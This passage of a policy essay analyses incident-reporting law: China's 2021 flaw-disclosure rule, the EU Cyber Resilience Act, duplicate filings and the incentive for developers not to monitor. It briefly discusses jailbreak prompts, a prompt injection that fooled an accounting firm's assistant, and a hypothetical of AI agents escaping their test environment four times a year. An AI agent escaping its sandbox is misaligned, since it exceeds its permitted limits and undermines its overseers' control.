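China's rule, in force since September 1, 2021, covers far more flaws. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), vendors must report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Researchers may not publish details before a fix is available, and they may not share them with foreign organizations other than the vendor.

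| | EU Cyber Resilience Act | China's 2021 rule |
|---|---|---|
| What companies must report | Flaws that attackers are using, and severe incidents | Flaws in their products, whether or not anyone has used them |
| Deadline | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for an assessment | 48 hours |
| Who receives the report | National response teams and ENISA | The industry ministry, which shares it with the police ministry and the national response center |
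| Publication before a fix | The Act doesn't forbid it | Forbidden unless the researcher coordinates with the vendor and the ministry |

In *Sleight of hand*, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) traced where the Chinese reports go. The national response center shares its database with partner organizations, including a known military contractor and a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. So the reports can reach people whose job is hacking, though it is harder to show that those people use them.

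*China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, states flatly that China's spy agency exploits flaws submitted to the government. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that leaked chats from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, mention a request to the police ministry for flaws that contestants had found at a hacking competition. The request suggests that the police ministry had a supply of such flaws, but they came from a contest, not from companies obeying the 2021 rule. China's Foreign Ministry says the reporting rules are meant to prevent leaks. Cary and Del Rosso calculate that 151 security companies also supply the spy agency with at least 1,955 flaws a year under a separate partnership program.

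If the 2021 rule helped state hacking, Chinese groups might be expected to use more zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists. Microsoft reported an increase in 2022 and called it a "likely" result of the rule, though it had less than a year of data. Later counts are inconclusive. Google's *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* attributed seven zero-days to Chinese groups in 2022 and 12 in 2023. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) attributed at least ten to them in 2025, twice as many as in 2024.

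Recorded Future's *China’s Zero-Day Pipeline* interprets the drop in attacks after 2023 as a possible sign that China is saving its best software flaws for a crisis. That could be true, but attack counts can't test the theory if a rise and a fall would both support it. The counts also include only attacks that somebody detected and traced to China. None of these sources follows a particular flaw from a company's mandatory report to an attack.

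There is better evidence that defenders lost information. China's public database of flaws in industrial control systems listed a few hundred a year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. A foreign company told Cary and Del Rosso that it reported flaws in its products to the ministry but received no reports in return, and that researchers in China were sending it far fewer than before. After an engineer at Alibaba found the Log4j flaw in 2021 and told the software's maintainers, the ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months, apparently because Alibaba had not told the ministry promptly (Atlantic Council, *Dragon Tails*, 2022). Cary and Del Rosso also see a possible benefit. They could not confirm that Chinese security companies can read the ministry's database, but companies with access could start blocking attacks before a patch exists.

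The EU's rule is much less risky than China's because it covers only flaws that attackers are already exploiting. But European governments also have intelligence services that could use the reported flaws, and an explicit ban on offensive use would not hinder defenders.

### AI flaws that stay open

A leaked report is dangerous until someone fixes the flaw it describes. For ordinary software, Cary and Del Rosso cite an average of nine days between report and patch in 2018 and 2019. If each of the 28 bodies that might hold a European report had a 1% chance per year of leaking it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak in nine days would be about 0.7%. For a weakness in an AI model that stays open for a year, the chance would be about 25%.

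A report about an AI system can also be easier to misuse than one about an ordinary software flaw. A prompt that defeats a model's defenses works as soon as someone pastes it in, possibly on several companies' models, while an attacker may have to turn the description of a software flaw into a working program before using it.

An early warning about an AI flaw should therefore include the affected product, what attackers are doing with the flaw and whether they are still active, but not the prompt. The vendor and one technical body could hold the working example. The EU's timetable helps a little because either a mitigating measure or a true fix starts the 14-day countdown to the final report, as Markovic (2026) notes in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*. The maker of the accounting firm's assistant could therefore complete the report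 after adding an approval step like the one suggested.

Bieringer and colleagues propose "disclosure datasets", in which companies pool harmful inputs and release them in batches. The datasets would spread the cost of preparing defenses, and one company's attack data would help every developer harden its next model. They suit common, minor attacks, for which individual reports would not be worth the cost.

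Publishing reported inputs in batches works badly for urgent incidents. If a batch comes out every three months, an input waits about 45 days on average, and in that time thieves could try a false-refund trick on every company with a similar assistant. A published batch also gives attackers a collection of inputs to use on any target that has not updated its defenses. And a developer that trains its model to refuse the listed inputs may learn little about slightly different ones, an arms race that Bieringer and colleagues themselves describe. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a dataset makes models safer.

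A workable version would probably send a separate, immediate warning about anything attackers were using to cause serious harm. The rest could go to vetted developers first and to the public later. The organizers could withhold a fifth of the inputs and use them to test whether the new defenses work on attacks the developers haven't seen. They would also have to require contributions, which the US government's automated sharing system did not do.

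### One attack, fourteen filings

Suppose an American company sells an AI assistant that customers install on their computers, and runs the cloud service behind it. Its main EU office is in Belgium. Attackers exploit a flaw in the assistant and copy patient records from an Italian hospital and employee records from a publicly traded American manufacturer. The employees live in three states that require notice to the attorney general, and the manufacturer decides that the theft is material to investors.

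| Who files | Law | Recipient | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Cyber Resilience Act | Belgian response team, through ENISA's platform | 3 |
| AI company | NIS2, as a cloud provider | Belgian cybersecurity authority | 3 |
| Hospital | NIS2 | Italian response team | 3 |
| Hospital | General Data Protection Regulation | Italian data-protection authority | 1 |
| Manufacturer | SEC disclosure rule | Investors | 1 |
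| Manufacturer | State breach laws | Three attorneys general | 3 |

That makes 14 documents, not counting letters to patients and employees or the AI company's messages to its two customers. Seven are due within three days of the company or hospital learning of the attack, when the few people preparing them are also trying to stop it. The total could rise if the incident also counted as serious under the AI Act, or once CISA's delayed reporting rule takes effect.

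When many companies reuse the same model, one flaw can lead to many reports. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* says that when attackers exploit a flaw in a third-party component, each manufacturer that has built the component into a product must report it after confirming that its product is affected. If 40 companies used the same vulnerable model in their products, the authorities could receive 120 documents about one flaw, three from each company. Bieringer and colleagues recommend that each report give the exact version of the model, which would at least let officials see that all 40 companies were describing the same model.

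Some of these filings are useful, because investors need to know what the attack means for the company, while a data-protection authority needs to know what happened to the patients. The clearest waste in the example is that the AI company sends six documents about a single attack to authorities in the same country.

American companies have similar complaints. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes a July 2026 panel at which the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, heard from six industry representatives. A credit union might have to report one incident within 72 hours to its own regulator and within 24 to 72 hours to CISA under the draft rule. Companies covered by the SEC's rule have four business days, and every regime defines an incident differently. The rules do overlap, although the six panelists mostly speak for regulated companies and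 aren't a neutral sample. The office counted 117 federal cybersecurity regulations from 37 agencies, but most of them don't concern incident reports, including all but two of the 19 in energy.

Electric companies can use the Department of Energy's incident form to satisfy the industry's separate reliability standard, which is a small example of how to reduce duplicate reporting. The government says CISA's final rule will go further. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting it to existing requirements (Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026)), but companies can't check this until CISA publishes the text.

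ENISA's platform already spares manufacturers from reporting to each member state separately, but a company that picks the wrong national team may have to file again. Staff also have to type every notification into a web form because the first version doesn't accept reports directly from a company's own software.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a broader single entry point for reports under NIS2, the data-protection regulation and several other laws, which ENISA would also run. If one staged report from each organization satisfied every EU law in the example, the AI company and the hospital would file three documents each, or six in total instead of ten. They would still have to make the four American filings, so the overall total would fall from 14 to 10.

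Agencies that adopt a shared form would also have to agree on what counts as an incident and when the deadline starts, which is harder. Otherwise, companies would still need lawyers to work out which boxes to fill in. A single portal is also a more valuable target for thieves. It can send a report written to get technical help to an agency that issues fines, so any limits on how officials may use the report have to apply to everyone who receives it.

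### When it pays not to look

Most reporting duties start when a company learns of an incident. This is fair, since a company can't report an incident it doesn't know about, but it gives companies a reason to avoid finding out about incidents.

Consider a developer whose agents break out of their test environment four times a year. Monitoring would cost $1 million a year and catch every escape early, which would save the developer $0.5 million each time in damage to its own systems. Reporting an escape costs $2 million. If the developer stays silent, each escape has a 10% chance of becoming public, at a loss of $12 million. These figures are invented, and they give the developer three options:

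- Monitoring and hiding the escapes costs $1 million − 4 × $0.5 million + 4 × 0.1 × $12 million = $3.8 million.
- Monitoring and reporting them costs $1 million − 4 × $0.5 million + 4 × $2 million = $7 million.
- Not monitoring costs 4 × 0.1 × $12 million = $4.8 million.

Without a reporting law, the developer monitors its agents and hides any escapes it finds. If a law adds a $10 million fine for each hidden escape that comes to light, hiding escapes costs the developer $7.8 million, which is more than reporting them would cost. But not monitoring still costs only $4.8 million, because a developer can't hide an escape it never knew about. So the developer stops monitoring, and the law produces no reports, however large the fine is.

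A duty to monitor can make reporting the cheapest choice. If the developer also faced a $3 million annual fine for running agents without monitoring, not looking for incidents would cost $7.8 million, more than reporting them. The fine can be fairly small because an inspector can check whether a monitoring system exists without finding any incidents, so the chance of detection is close to 100%, compared with 10% for a hidden escape.

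The Cyber Resilience Act currently has this gap. Its reporting duty took effect in September 2026, but its requirements for testing products and handling flaws don't apply until December 2027. For those 15 months, the Act requires manufacturers to report attacks they know about but not to look for them, although other laws may. ENISA also confirms that the Act doesn't require a company to report attacks on a flaw if it knew of them before September 11, 2026.

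No study measures how often companies avoid looking for this reason. Detection in 2026 could just as well have been slow because companies had far too many agents to watch. But lawyers' advice against putting findings in writing at least suggests that companies respond to the risks of knowing too much.

Some laws start the reporting deadline when a company should have known about an incident. American health-privacy rules treat a breach as discovered on the first day the organization would have known about it with reasonable diligence. That removes much of the reward for ignorance, but a court has to decide afterward what a diligent company would have noticed. A duty to monitor specific things, such as an agent's connections to outside systems, is easier for a company to follow and for an inspector to check.

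Monitoring is of limited use without logs. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems require automatic logs, which providers must generally keep for at least six months. Six months would barely have been enough for Anthropic's visa applications, so a year would be safer. But an AI assistant's logs can contain medical questions, passwords and company secrets, so keeping them for a long time creates a security risk. Some customers also pay for a promise that the developer will keep nothing. A law could limit the duty to keep logs to records of what an agent did, such as the sites it contacted and the files it changed, and leave out the text of conversations unless an alert had gone off.

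### More reports than officials can handle

European data-protection authorities received an average of 363 breach notifications a day in the year to January 2025, according to a survey by the law firm DLA Piper. CISA's 2024 draft rule implied roughly 25,000 incident reports a year in the United States. CISA would need about 30 analysts to read them if each report took two hours, or about 235 if each took two working days.

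CISA lost around a third of its workforce in 2025. In *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, Geller (2026) reported in September that the agency was preparing to hire roughly 250 people to rebuild its core teams. Thorough work on every incident report could take up nearly all of these new hires. European teams are also short of time. ENISA advises manufacturers not to register on its platform until they have something to report, to limit the work of verifying them.

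A report that nobody reads does more harm than good. The company has paid to write it, and another database now holds details of an unfixed flaw, without any warning reaching other potential victims.

Short first notices and monthly totals for minor attacks would reduce the workload. An agency could also accept reports directly from companies' software. AI can help sort reports and group those about the same flaw, though a model that reads text from strangers is exposed to the same kind of hidden instruction that fooled the accounting firm's assistant. Legislators should also fund the analysts before the reporting duty starts. ENISA has in effect limited its intake by postponing voluntary reports, including those of near misses, until a later phase. That was probably sensible for a new system, but it delays some of the most useful information.

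### Small companies and open models

Much of the cost of complying with a reporting law doesn't depend on a company's size. Someone has to learn the rules, prepare the forms and be reachable on weekends. If that work cost $150,000 a year, it would take 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $1.5 million and 0.001% of the revenue of one that earns $15 billion.

Many small companies may not know they have a duty to report. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Cyber Resilience Act, a higher share than the year before. Greenbone sells security products and benefits from alarm about the Act, but the survey came from two open-source organizations. Open-source foundations complained in 2023 that lawmakers were drafting the Act without hearing enough from them, although their software makes up more than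 70% of the contents of digital products in Europe (Harris (2023), in *Open Letter to the European Commission on the Cyber Resilience Act*).

Under the final Act, small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. Organizations that support open-source projects without selling them don't have to report until December 2027 and can't be fined at all. The computing threshold in California's SB 53 also exempts most small developers.

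Exempting small companies altogether would be a mistake, because a model's reach doesn't depend on its maker's revenue. A team of five can release a model that thousands of companies build into their products. Regulators could reasonably excuse that team from audits and long reports but still expect a brief report when it learns that attackers are exploiting the model.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can't see what happens on other people's computers, so they have no logs to keep. They also can't recall or repair the copies. A duty to monitor every use would effectively ban the release of such models. Companies that run open models for paying customers can watch for attacks and cut off access, so a law could make them responsible for monitoring use and reporting incidents. It could ask the original developer only to publish a contact address, pass on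 serious warnings and say which versions are affected.
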